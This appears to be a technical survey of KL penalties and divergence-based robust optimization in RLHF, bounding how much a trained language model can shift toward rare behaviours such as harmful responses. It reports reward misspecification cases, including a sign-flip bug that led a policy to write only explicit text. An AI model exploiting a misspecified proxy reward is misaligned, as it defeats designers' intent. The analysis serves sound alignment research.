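# What divergence penalties and trust regions guarantee about aligned language models under distribution shift

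## Background: reward training, reference models and three kinds of shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards the responses people prefer. Developers first train a separate scoring model on human judgments, then update the language model so that its responses score higher. Most versions also limit how far the language model may move from its starting point, as measured by a divergence, a number for how much two probability distributions differ. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), an older field between statistics and operations research, uses the same divergences to prove worst-case guarantees. Whether the limit in RLHF provides a similar guarantee depends on which distributions the divergence compares and who chooses among them.

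### The objective and its solution

The language model is a policy π, which gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. Developers measure how far π has moved from a fixed reference policy π0, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. The reference policy produces two responses to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and a neural network learns a reward r(x,y) from many such choices. The network relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y1 to y2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x,y2) − r(x,y1))). If y1's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it about 73% of the time. The learned r is the proxy reward. The true reward, the quality the designers want, enters the computation only through those human choices.

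Training then looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over the training prompts,

(mean of r(x,y) over responses from π) − β · KL(π||π0).

The KL divergence KL(π||π0) is the mean of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses from π. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. The reference penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a per-token form, in which the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, while each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own penalty of β times the difference in its log-probability between π and π0.

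The KL penalty was in use several years before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a small network that had learned melodies from data and trained a copy of it to follow rules of music theory, penalizing KL divergence from the frozen original. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory, and used the penalty because no set of rules fully captures good music. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward learned from human comparisons. They also trained without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward, and the policy produced nearly identical samples, with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

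A reference penalty depends on the policy's total distance from one fixed model, however many updates it took to get there. A step trust region limits only how far a single update can move the policy from the one that generated the samples, so many small permitted steps can still end far from the start. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the KL formula but replaces the initial policy with the previous iteration's policy, and notes that this weakens the regularization. Lambert reports in a 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, that the reference penalty is disappearing from training recipes for tool-using agents.

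For a single prompt the penalized objective has an exact solution. Write the reward as β log exp(r/β). Both terms are then averages of logarithms under π, and they combine into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π||πopt), where πopt(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x), the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one and does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so πopt is the best policy and β log Z(x) is the best attainable value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the algebra line by line. πopt multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β), then divides by Z(x).

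Take a prompt with only three possible responses, set β = 1, and choose rewards whose exponentials are whole numbers.

| Response | π0 | r | exp(r/β) | π0 · exp(r/β) | πopt | πopt/π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.079 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 |

The products add up to Z = 2. Under πopt the mean reward is 1.040 and the KL divergence from π0 is 0.347 nats, so the objective is 0.693, which matches the formula's value of log 2. The reference policy has an objective of 0.416. Always answering C gives the full reward of 2.079 but a divergence of log 10 = 2.303 nats, so the objective is −0.223. Halving β to 0.5 raises the probability of C to 0.78 and the divergence to 1.34 nats.

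This means πopt has the highest mean proxy reward of any policy that diverges no further from π0 than it does, since a policy with more reward and no more divergence would score higher on the objective. A penalty therefore acts like a hard limit on divergence, except that the designer chooses the penalty's weight and finds out afterwards what limit it implies.

Real training reaches this optimum only approximately. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of πopt in their sentiment task by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, their trained policy had a much lower reward than πopt at the same KL, and longer training closed most of the gap. The divergences are also much larger than in the toy example. For the runs with human feedback, they adjusted β to hold the divergence at 6 nats in one task and 10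 in the other, for continuations of at most 24 tokens. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about e^10, or 22,000, times as probable under π as under π0.

### Other ways to measure the distance

KL is an f-divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, which is the average of f(u) under π0, where u = π/π0 and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The table lists the f-divergences used later, with their values for two pairs of distributions. One pair is πopt against π0 from the toy example. In the other, training raises the probability of a single rare response from 0.001 to 0.1 and reduces the probabilities of all other responses proportionally.

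| Divergence | f(u) | Toy example | Rare response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of π from π0 | u log u | 0.347 | 0.367 |
| KL of π0 from π | −log u | 0.277 | 0.100 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 1.05 | 9.81 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | 0.30 | 0.099 |
| Ratio bound (smallest M that holds) | 0 up to M, infinite above | 4 | 100 |

Much of the alignment literature calls the top row "reverse KL". The second row averages under the reference policy, so it mainly penalizes π for rarely giving responses that π0 gave often. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. In the toy example, that event is "the response is C", which has probability 0.4 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other. The ratio bound is the extreme case, which prohibits raising any response's probability more than M-fold.

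The two pairs have almost the same KL, so a limit of 0.37 nats allows both. Chi-squared is over nine times as large for the pair with the rare response, because it squares the ratio of 100 where KL takes the logarithm. If the ratio is at most M everywhere, KL(π||π0) is at most log M and chi-squared is at most M − 1, but a small KL does not limit the ratio for any particular rare response.

The choice of f also affects how strongly the optimized policy favors high-reward responses. Wu and colleagues show that, for a suitable f, the best policy multiplies π0 by the inverse of the derivative f′, applied to (r − λ)/β, where λ is a constant for each prompt. This multiplier is exponential in the reward for KL but linear for chi-squared, with negative values set to zero, so a response with an extremely high score gains much less probability under chi-squared than under KL.

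Every divergence in the table except total variation and the second KL is infinite unless the trained model gives zero probability to every response that has zero probability under π0. This condition is called absolute continuity. It excludes little in practice, since a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability.

### Three shifts

"Distribution shift" in the alignment literature can mean at least three things, and the KL penalty bears on them very unequally.

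Training itself causes an output shift, in which the policy's responses come to differ from the reference policy's on the same prompts. In the toy example, C goes from 10% of responses to 40%. KL(π||π0) measures this shift.

Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. A divergence between two policies does not measure this difference. Suppose the proxy is right about A and B but gives C a reward of 2.079 when its true reward is −1. The true mean reward then falls from 0.108 under π0 to −0.192 under πopt, but the KL divergence is still 0.347 nats. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally produced an extreme case when a bug flipped the sign of their reward. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned overnight to write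 only such text.

The main argument for the penalty is that output shift is linked to reward error. The reward model was trained on responses from the reference policy, so it should be most reliable on responses like those. Rafailov and colleagues defend the KL term on this ground, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives it as one of two reasons for including the term. The argument assumes that the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's own responses, including the rare ones that strong optimization will make more common, and the KL term cannot verify this.

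Prompt shift is a difference between the prompts used in training and those seen in deployment. The penalty is averaged over training prompts, so the policy's responses to prompts that never occur in training do not affect it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) therefore handles prompt shift separately, using a total-variation ball around the distribution of training prompts, and keeps the comparison with the reference policy.

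Experimenters can vary the prompts and the responses independently. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation* (2023) tests reward models under a shift in the prompts, in the responses and in both. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced* (2024) compares an ordinary reward model with the reward implicit in direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model. It tests prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluating on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers for both. It tests response shift with new responses from other models. DPO's implicit reward did worse under both shifts.

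Of the three, then, the penalty measures only output shift, and only on the training prompts.

### Who moves inside the ball

DRO works with a divergence ball, the set of all distributions within a given divergence of a central one, typically the distribution of the observed data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes a decision-maker who looks for the decision with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in the ball. An imaginary adversary chooses that distribution by shifting probability onto the cases where the decision does badly. If the real distribution lies in the ball, the decision's expected loss is no higher than it is under the adversary's distribution.

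In alignment training, the ball surrounds the reference policy, and the optimizer moves inside it towards the highest proxy reward. The algebra is the same as for the worst distribution in a KL ball, which, according to a theorem in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is found by multiplying each data point's weight by exp(loss/λ) and rescaling. Replacing loss with reward and λ with β gives πopt. The adversary in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) even reweights a policy, making its worst actions more frequent.

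In the toy example, an adversary of the same strength would reweight π0 by exp(−r). That gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.02, with a mean proxy reward of 0.17 at a distance of 0.10 nats from π0. No distribution within that distance has a lower mean, so 0.17 is a guaranteed minimum. The optimizer instead quadruples the probability of C, which also quadruples the error if C is the response that the proxy misjudges. It favors responses with high r, and r can be high because the response is good or because r is wrong.

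Kuhn and colleagues mention an "optimistic counterpart" of DRO, which plans for the best distribution in the set and appears in algorithms that explore uncertain options. Alignment training is formally closer to this than to DRO proper, because the KL term limits the policy being trained, which the optimizer chooses. The literature sometimes conflates the two. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) claims that DPO is "implicitly a pointwise DRO", with a worst-case distribution inside a divergence limit, but it also says that changing β changes the space in which DPO searches for a better policy.

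DRO's results can still be useful for alignment despite the reversal, because a worst-case bound over a ball holds at every point in the ball, including the one the optimizer reaches. However, using such a bound requires knowing how the bounded quantity behaves under the reference policy. We can estimate this for the proxy reward by sampling from the reference policy and scoring the samples, but it is much harder to estimate for the true reward.

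## What robust optimization proves over a divergence ball

A distributionally robust optimization (DRO) guarantee is an upper bound on the expected loss of one fixed decision under every distribution in a chosen set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined this way includes many implausible cases. Researchers later turned to balls of adjustable size around the distribution of the observed data.

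### From a search over distributions to a search over numbers

Let P be the distribution of the data, ℓ the loss of a model on one example, and ρ the radius of the ball. Write E_Q for the mean under a distribution Q. DRO picks the model with the smallest value of

max E_Q[ℓ] over all Q with D(Q||P) ≤ ρ.

The maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula replaces it with a minimum over one or two numbers. For KL the derivation takes three lines. Pick any λ > 0 and any Q in the ball, and write

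E_Q[ℓ] = (E_Q[ℓ] − λ·KL(Q||P)) + λ·KL(Q||P).

The last term is at most λρ, because Q lies in the ball. The bracket is the RLHF objective with loss in place of reward, so its largest possible value is λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)], the counterpart of β log Z(x). Together,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

This holds for every λ, so the smallest right-hand side is also a valid ceiling. The ceiling is exact. The distribution that maximizes the bracket multiplies P by exp(ℓ/λ) and rescales, and if we choose λ so that this distribution sits at distance ρ, both inequalities become equalities. (If the radius is so large that no such λ exists, the worst case is simply the maximum loss, and the formula approaches it as λ goes to zero.)

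Other f-divergences need a second number. Let u be the ratio Q/P for each example. The adversary maximizes E_P[uℓ] subject to E_P[u] = 1 and E_P[f(u)] ≤ ρ. Attaching a multiplier η to the first constraint and λ to the second gives

λρ + η + E_P[u(ℓ − η) − λf(u)].

Now u appears only inside the mean, so we can maximize over it one example at a time. Let f*(s) be the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The worst-case loss is then the minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of

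λρ + η + λE_P[f*((ℓ − η)/λ)].

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, simplify this for the Cressie–Read family, in which f(u) = (u^k − ku + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)). KL is the limit as k falls to 1, and k = 2 gives half the chi-squared divergence as defined in the Background, so a chi-squared radius of 1 here is 0.5 in their units. For k > 1, set k* = k/(k − 1). The multiplier λ drops out, and the worst-case loss is the minimum over η of

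c · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*) + η, with c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

When k = 2, we can remove λ from the dual by minimizing over it explicitly. In this case f*(s) = ((s + 1)₊² − 1)/2, where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. Substituting this and shifting η by λ turns the dual into A/(2λ) + λ(1 + 2ρ)/2 + η, where A = E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]. The minimizing λ is √(A/(1 + 2ρ)), which leaves √((1 + 2ρ)A) + η.

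In this form, the chi-squared adversary weights examples in proportion to (ℓ − η)₊, so those with a loss below η contribute nothing. The KL adversary also shifts probability toward high losses, but in proportion to exp(ℓ/λ), so every example keeps some weight. Under a ratio bound M, the adversary puts the maximum weight M on the worst 1/M of the data and ignores the rest, which gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over that worst share. Duchi and Namkoong note that CVaR is also the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least 1/M of the data, even if nobody has labelled that subpopulation.

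### A classifier with 1% error

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of examples, and let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. All errors look alike to the adversary, who therefore chooses a single number q, the new share of errors. Each error gets weight q/0.01 and each correct example gets (1 − q)/0.99, so

KL(Q||P) = q log(q/0.01) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.99).

At q = 0.0805, the two terms are 0.168 and −0.068, which add up to 0.1. At q = 0.357, they are 1.278 and −0.278, which add up to 1. So the worst-case error is about 8% for a radius of 0.1 and 36% for a radius of 1. The dual gives the same answer. For the smaller radius, the best λ is 0.463, and 0.463 × 0.1 + 0.463 × log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(1/0.463)) = 0.0463 + 0.0342 = 0.0805.

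The chi-squared divergence simplifies to (q − 0.01)²/(0.01 × 0.99). Setting it to 1 gives q = 0.01 + √0.0099 = 0.109, which is the mean loss plus one standard deviation. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the worst case in a chi-squared ball of radius ρ to the mean plus √ρ standard deviations.

The same steps for more accurate classifiers show how differently the balls treat rare errors.

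| Ordinary error | KL radius 0.1 | KL radius 1 | Chi-squared radius 1 | Ratio bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 35.7% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 22.1% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Reducing the ordinary error a hundredfold reduces the worst-case error a hundredfold under a ratio bound and about tenfold under chi-squared. Under KL with radius 1, it only slightly more than halves the worst-case error. To get the worst-case error down to 1% in that ball, the ordinary error would have to be about 10^−46, and no test set could confirm such a rate. The KL guarantee also becomes vacuous once ρ reaches log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats, because the ball then contains a distribution on which a classifier with 1% ordinary error is always wrong. Ziegler and colleagues ran their language models at 6 and 10 nats from the reference policy, so a KL ball of that size would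 guarantee nothing about an event with a probability of 1% under the reference.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The adversary can only reweight P, because every Q in the ball is absolutely continuous with respect to P and so gives zero probability to any event with zero probability under P. With a finite sample, the adversary can only reweight the observed examples, so it cannot add inputs that the sample lacks. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, express the worst case on a batch as a choice of one weight per example. The weights must average 1, and for chi-squared divergence their mean square can be at most 1 + 2ρ in Duchi and Namkoong's units.

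Duchi and Namkoong illustrated this limitation by training linear classifiers, on features from a fixed network, to recognize handwritten digits, with between 0 and 10% of the training images replaced by typed digits. With 10% typed images, DRO with a large chi-squared ball cut the error on typed digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. With 0.17% typed images, it cut the error on typed nines, a hard case, from 19% to 10.8%. With no typed images, the error on typed digits barely changed, from 17.4% to 16.8%, and the error on typed sixes rose from 35.6% to 38.4%. The reweighting needed only a few typed images to reduce the error substantially, but it could not do so without any.

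Wasserstein balls can include distributions that put probability on new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving 1% of the probability from 0 to 1,000 therefore gives a Wasserstein distance of 10, although the total variation distance is small. If every reading in a dataset is 20.0 and every reading in deployment is 20.1, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1, but the KL divergence is infinite. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that KL and chi-squared balls leave out too many relevant distributions for this reason. In its numerical comparison, a ball based on Burg entropy, which is KL taken in the opposite direction, produced a lopsided worst-case distribution with gaps, while the Wasserstein ball produced a more realistic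 one.

Duchi and Namkoong point out that Wasserstein problems are tractable only in restrictive settings, whereas divergence balls scale to large problems. A Wasserstein ball also requires a distance between individual inputs. Sensor readings have a natural one, but for text the designer has to invent it, and the guarantee is only as meaningful as that distance.

The designer must choose the radius of any divergence ball before seeing the shift. Researchers use the radius for two unrelated purposes. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, the worst case is a confidence bound on the loss under P and does not cover deployment on other data. Protection against a real shift requires a radius that stays fixed as n grows. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose that radius and the divergence, but they suggest two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training data by outcome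 value, split it into five groups, and keep the settings that do best on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a population known to be difficult. Neither rule guarantees that the eventual shift will fall inside the ball.

The guarantee also needs enough data, since P is known only through a sample. For losses between 0 and a fixed maximum, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the learned model's worst-case loss approaches the best attainable at the rate n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in general. For chi-squared, k* is 2, which gives the usual rate of 1/√n, so halving the excess loss takes four times as much data. At k = 1.5 it takes eight times as much, and at k = 1.1, close to KL, about two thousand times. More data is needed because a rare event with high loss can dominate the worst case while hardly appearing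 in the sample. These results don't cover KL, and for unbounded losses the worst case under KL is infinite unless E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is finite for some λ.

In *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) determine, up to logarithmic factors, how many examples a learner needs to find a classifier whose worst-case error is within ε of the best in its class. The number is proportional to d, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The table gives the other factors at a fixed radius.

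| | Some classifier in the class is perfect | No such assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | d/ε | d/ε² |
| Chi-squared ball, earlier upper bounds | d/ε² | d/ε⁴ |
| Chi-squared ball, new result | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Cressie–Read ball of order k > 1 | d/ε^k* | d/ε^max(k*, 2) |

The left-hand column follows the pattern of the worked example. Under chi-squared, a worst-case error of ε requires a much smaller ordinary error, roughly ε². Without the assumption of a perfect classifier, robustness in a chi-squared ball adds no power of 1/ε to the amount of data needed, although a larger radius still increases that amount.

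These counts hold for the hardest possible data distribution. Futami and Fujisawa instead bound, for a particular learning algorithm, the expected gap between the worst-case loss on held-out data and on training data. Their bound grows with the information that the model's predictions reveal about which examples it trained on, and the expected gap is zero if they reveal nothing.

### The record for trained classifiers

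In the worked example, the worst-case error depended only on the classifier's ordinary error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that this holds for f-divergence balls in general. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst case is already 100%. The most robust classifier is therefore the one that is most accurate on the training distribution. The guarantee still holds, but ordinary training provides it too. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that ordinary training attains their robust rates up to logarithmic factors.

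Because the error rate has no useful gradient, practitioners train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. For such losses, Hu and colleagues show that DRO and ordinary training lead to the same decisions when data is unlimited and the model class can represent any function. With finite data and a single numerical output, they show that any DRO solution is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, and it is not guaranteed to lower the error rate after a shift.

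They blame the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately, which lets it raise the weight wherever the loss is high. They instead let the adversary change only the proportions of groups that the designer has named, such as classes or subcategories, and keep the distribution inside each group fixed. They tested linear models with a KL radius of 0.5 and measured the error under the worst permitted change in subcategory proportions. On all four datasets, the plain KL ball did worse than ordinary training. On a letter-recognition task, for example, its error was 60.1%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary training. The group version reduced that error to 43.0%, but error without any shift rose from 17.5% to 34.2%.

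*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the group version, known as group DRO, to large neural networks. Each group combined a label with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, a dataset built for the paper, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and the smallest training group consists of 56 waterbirds on land. At first, group DRO often made no difference. On a task of recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with or without it. The networks had fitted the training data perfectly, so every group had almost zero training loss, and reweighting the groups could barely change the average loss.

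The method worked once early stopping or a heavy penalty on large network weights prevented a perfect fit. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for the best ordinarily trained network tested. The corresponding figures were 88.3% and 41.1% on hair color, and 77.7% and 66.0% on a language task in which the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Average accuracy was one to three points lower than with ordinary training stopped at the same stage. The result encouraged much further work, including work that applied DRO to preference data and rewards.

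*WILDS* (2020) tested group DRO more broadly, on ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, camera traps and countries. Group DRO scored below ordinary training on nine of them, though on some the difference was within the noise. On the tenth, which involved detecting toxic comments, it raised accuracy on the worst demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. That is the only dataset of the ten in which the shift is purely a change in the mix of known groups. The guarantee does not extend to a new hospital, because a new hospital is not a mixture of the old ones.

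Divergence balls without groups were also sensitive to outliers. *DORO* (2021) reports that outliers made training with chi-squared and CVaR balls unstable, with test accuracy jumping up and down while the robust loss fell steadily. Label noise that slightly affected ordinary training badly damaged both robust methods, because mislabelled examples have high losses and the adversary gives high-loss examples more weight. In the last row of the first table, a single bad example among 10,000 can receive 15.5% of the total weight in a KL ball of radius 1, and 1% in a chi-squared ball of the same nominal radius.

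*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares chi-squared, CVaR and group DRO with ordinary methods on 15 prediction tasks in areas such as health and credit. The robust methods tended to narrow the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but by lowering accuracy before it rather than raising accuracy after it. Across models and tasks, accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy after it.

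Recent work has mostly tried to describe the shift better. Group DRO assumes that the data within each group has the same distribution in deployment as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when this assumption fails by changing the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group. Most existing methods lost considerable accuracy on that group, while a method that also lets the adversary vary each group's own distribution stayed accurate. Group labels can also be hard to obtain. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested image classifiers on data with only eight training examples and two validation examples in a minority group. They found that automatic tools struggled to recover the group labels and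 that two validation examples were too few to choose settings reliably.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) avoids the need for labels by clustering the internal representations of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, and treating the clusters as groups. The method updates only 0.016% of the model's parameters. Ordinary training of those parameters gave an average worst-group accuracy of 47.3% on five benchmarks, and group DRO gave 72.6%. The gain depended on the data. In predicting incomes within single US states, the average gain over the unadapted model was only 4.3 points, and in Massachusetts worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

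## How far a bounded divergence limits outputs on the training prompts

The worst-case calculation for a classifier's errors also applies to a language model's responses. Let q be the probability that a response from the reference policy shows any given behavior, such as containing a working exploit. If the trained policy is within ρ nats of the reference policy, the behavior's new probability p has a maximum that depends only on q and ρ, so it holds for any proxy reward, however badly specified.

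### Rare behaviors in a KL ball

For a single prompt, divide the responses into those that show the behavior and those that do not. KL(π||π0) is then exactly the sum of three terms:

- p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the two-outcome KL;
- p times the KL divergence of π from π0 among the responses that show the behavior;
- 1 − p times the KL divergence of π from π0 among the other responses.

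The last two terms cannot be negative, so the two-outcome KL is at most ρ. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which replacing each response with a coarser label never increases the divergence. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, uses the same split in a proof.

The two-outcome KL is zero at p = q and strictly increases to log(1/q) at p = 1. For any ρ between 0 and log(1/q), it therefore equals ρ at exactly one p above q, which is the largest p the bound allows.

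| KL budget ρ | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in a million | q = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 nats | 91% | 48% | 32% |
| 10 nats | no limit | 76% | 52% |
| No limit above | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats | 20.7 nats |

A policy reaches the maximum by multiplying the probability of every response that shows the behavior by p/q and the probability of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The optimal policy πopt has this form when the reward gives one value to all responses that show the behavior and a single lower value to all others. A proxy reward that happens to favor the behavior can therefore lead the optimizer to the worst policy in the ball.

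As with rare classification errors, an output's rarity under the reference model does little to keep it rare within a KL ball, because the divergence needed to reach a given p grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same logarithm while studying how models learn to solve math problems. If a correct solution turns up once in N samples, raising its probability to η requires a divergence of about η log N nats, minus an entropy term of at most log 2. For N = 16 and η = 0.9, the total is 2.2 nats. The same formula applies to harmful responses, so a KL bound loose enough for the model to learn a rare correct proof also lets it learn a harmful response that was equally rare.

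*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the two-outcome KL to calculate how much divergence would reverse a model's choice between two options. Raising an option's probability from one in a million to 50% takes 6.2 nats. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained models at 6 and 10 nats.

Safety papers often use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, under which p exceeds q by at most √(ρ/2). *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses it to bound the change in a model's rate of harmful responses. The inequality is loose for rare behaviors. When q is one in a million and the divergence is 0.1 nats, it allows an increase of 22 percentage points, while the exact calculation allows only 1.2. At 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality places no limit on the increase.

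Training controls the KL divergence averaged over prompts, not the divergence on each one. Because the two-outcome KL is convex, the maximum still holds if p, q and ρ are all averages over the same prompts, but the probability of the behavior on individual prompts can be far higher. If the average divergence is 1 nat and q is one in a million on every prompt, the policy could diverge by 13.8 nats on each of 7% of the prompts, show the behavior every time on those, and remain unchanged on the rest.

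The developer also has to know q, the reference policy's probability of producing the behavior. If 10,000 samples from the reference policy contain no instance of the behavior, q is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A divergence bound of 1 nat then limits the trained policy's probability of the behavior to 18%, while a bound of 10 nats doesn't limit it at all. Showing with the same confidence that q is below one in a million would take about three million samples with no instance of the behavior.

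### The same behavior under other divergences

The yes-or-no labels give a limit for each of the other divergences too.

| Constraint | Limit on p | Example for q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared at most χ² | q + √(q(1 − q)χ²) | χ² = 1 gives 0.1% |
| Ratio bound M | Mq | M = 10 gives 0.001% |
| Total variation at most δ | q + δ | δ = 0.1 gives 10% |

The chi-squared limit comes from the same calculation as for the classifier. The ratio bound applies to each response separately, so adding up the probabilities of the responses that show the behavior gives a limit of Mq. The total variation limit follows from the definition. It is the weakest of the three for rare events, because it permits the same increase however small q is.

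A chi-squared divergence of 1 and a ratio bound of 10 are not comparable amounts of freedom, so it helps to measure one policy in every way at once. Best-of-n sampling is a good candidate because its divergences have simple formulas. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Rank the reference policy's responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If no single response carries much probability, the rank of an ordinary response is uniform, and the rank u of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). That density is also the ratio π/π0. Averaging its logarithm under the new policy gives

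KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and averaging its squared deviation from 1 under the old policy gives

chi-squared = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

The density never exceeds n, so best-of-n also satisfies a ratio bound of n. This bound holds for any reward, because best-of-n can return a response with the behavior only if at least one of its n samples has it, and the chance of that is at most nq.

The last three columns of the next table give the highest probability that each measure alone would permit for a one-in-a-million behavior.

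| n | KL | Chi-squared | Limit from KL | Limit from chi-squared | Limit from ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 6.3% | 0.11% | 0.0004% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 16.5% | 0.27% | 0.0016% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 31% | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 48% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

All three limits are valid for best-of-n, and the ratio bound is nearly exact when the proxy scores the behavior above everything else. A developer who knew only that a policy was 5.91 nats from its reference would have to allow for a 48% probability of the behavior. If the policy came from best-of-1,000, the probability is at most 0.1%. The guarantee depends heavily on how the optimizer distributes the divergence across outputs, which KL does not measure.

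*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula for best-of-n sampling, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. With n = 100 and no response likelier than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02 nats, so the formula works well for long free-form answers and badly for short ones.

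Their proof assumes finitely many possible responses and no tied rewards. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, replaces both with the assumption that best-of-n chooses among responses with the same reward in the same proportions as the reference policy, which random tie-breaking ensures. Mroueh also extends the result to other divergences and gives the chi-squared value above as an upper bound.

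Best-of-n and the KL-optimal policy πopt usually differ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that they coincide when the reward follows a suitably shifted exponential distribution. When the reward is normally distributed, the ratio πopt/π0 is unbounded.

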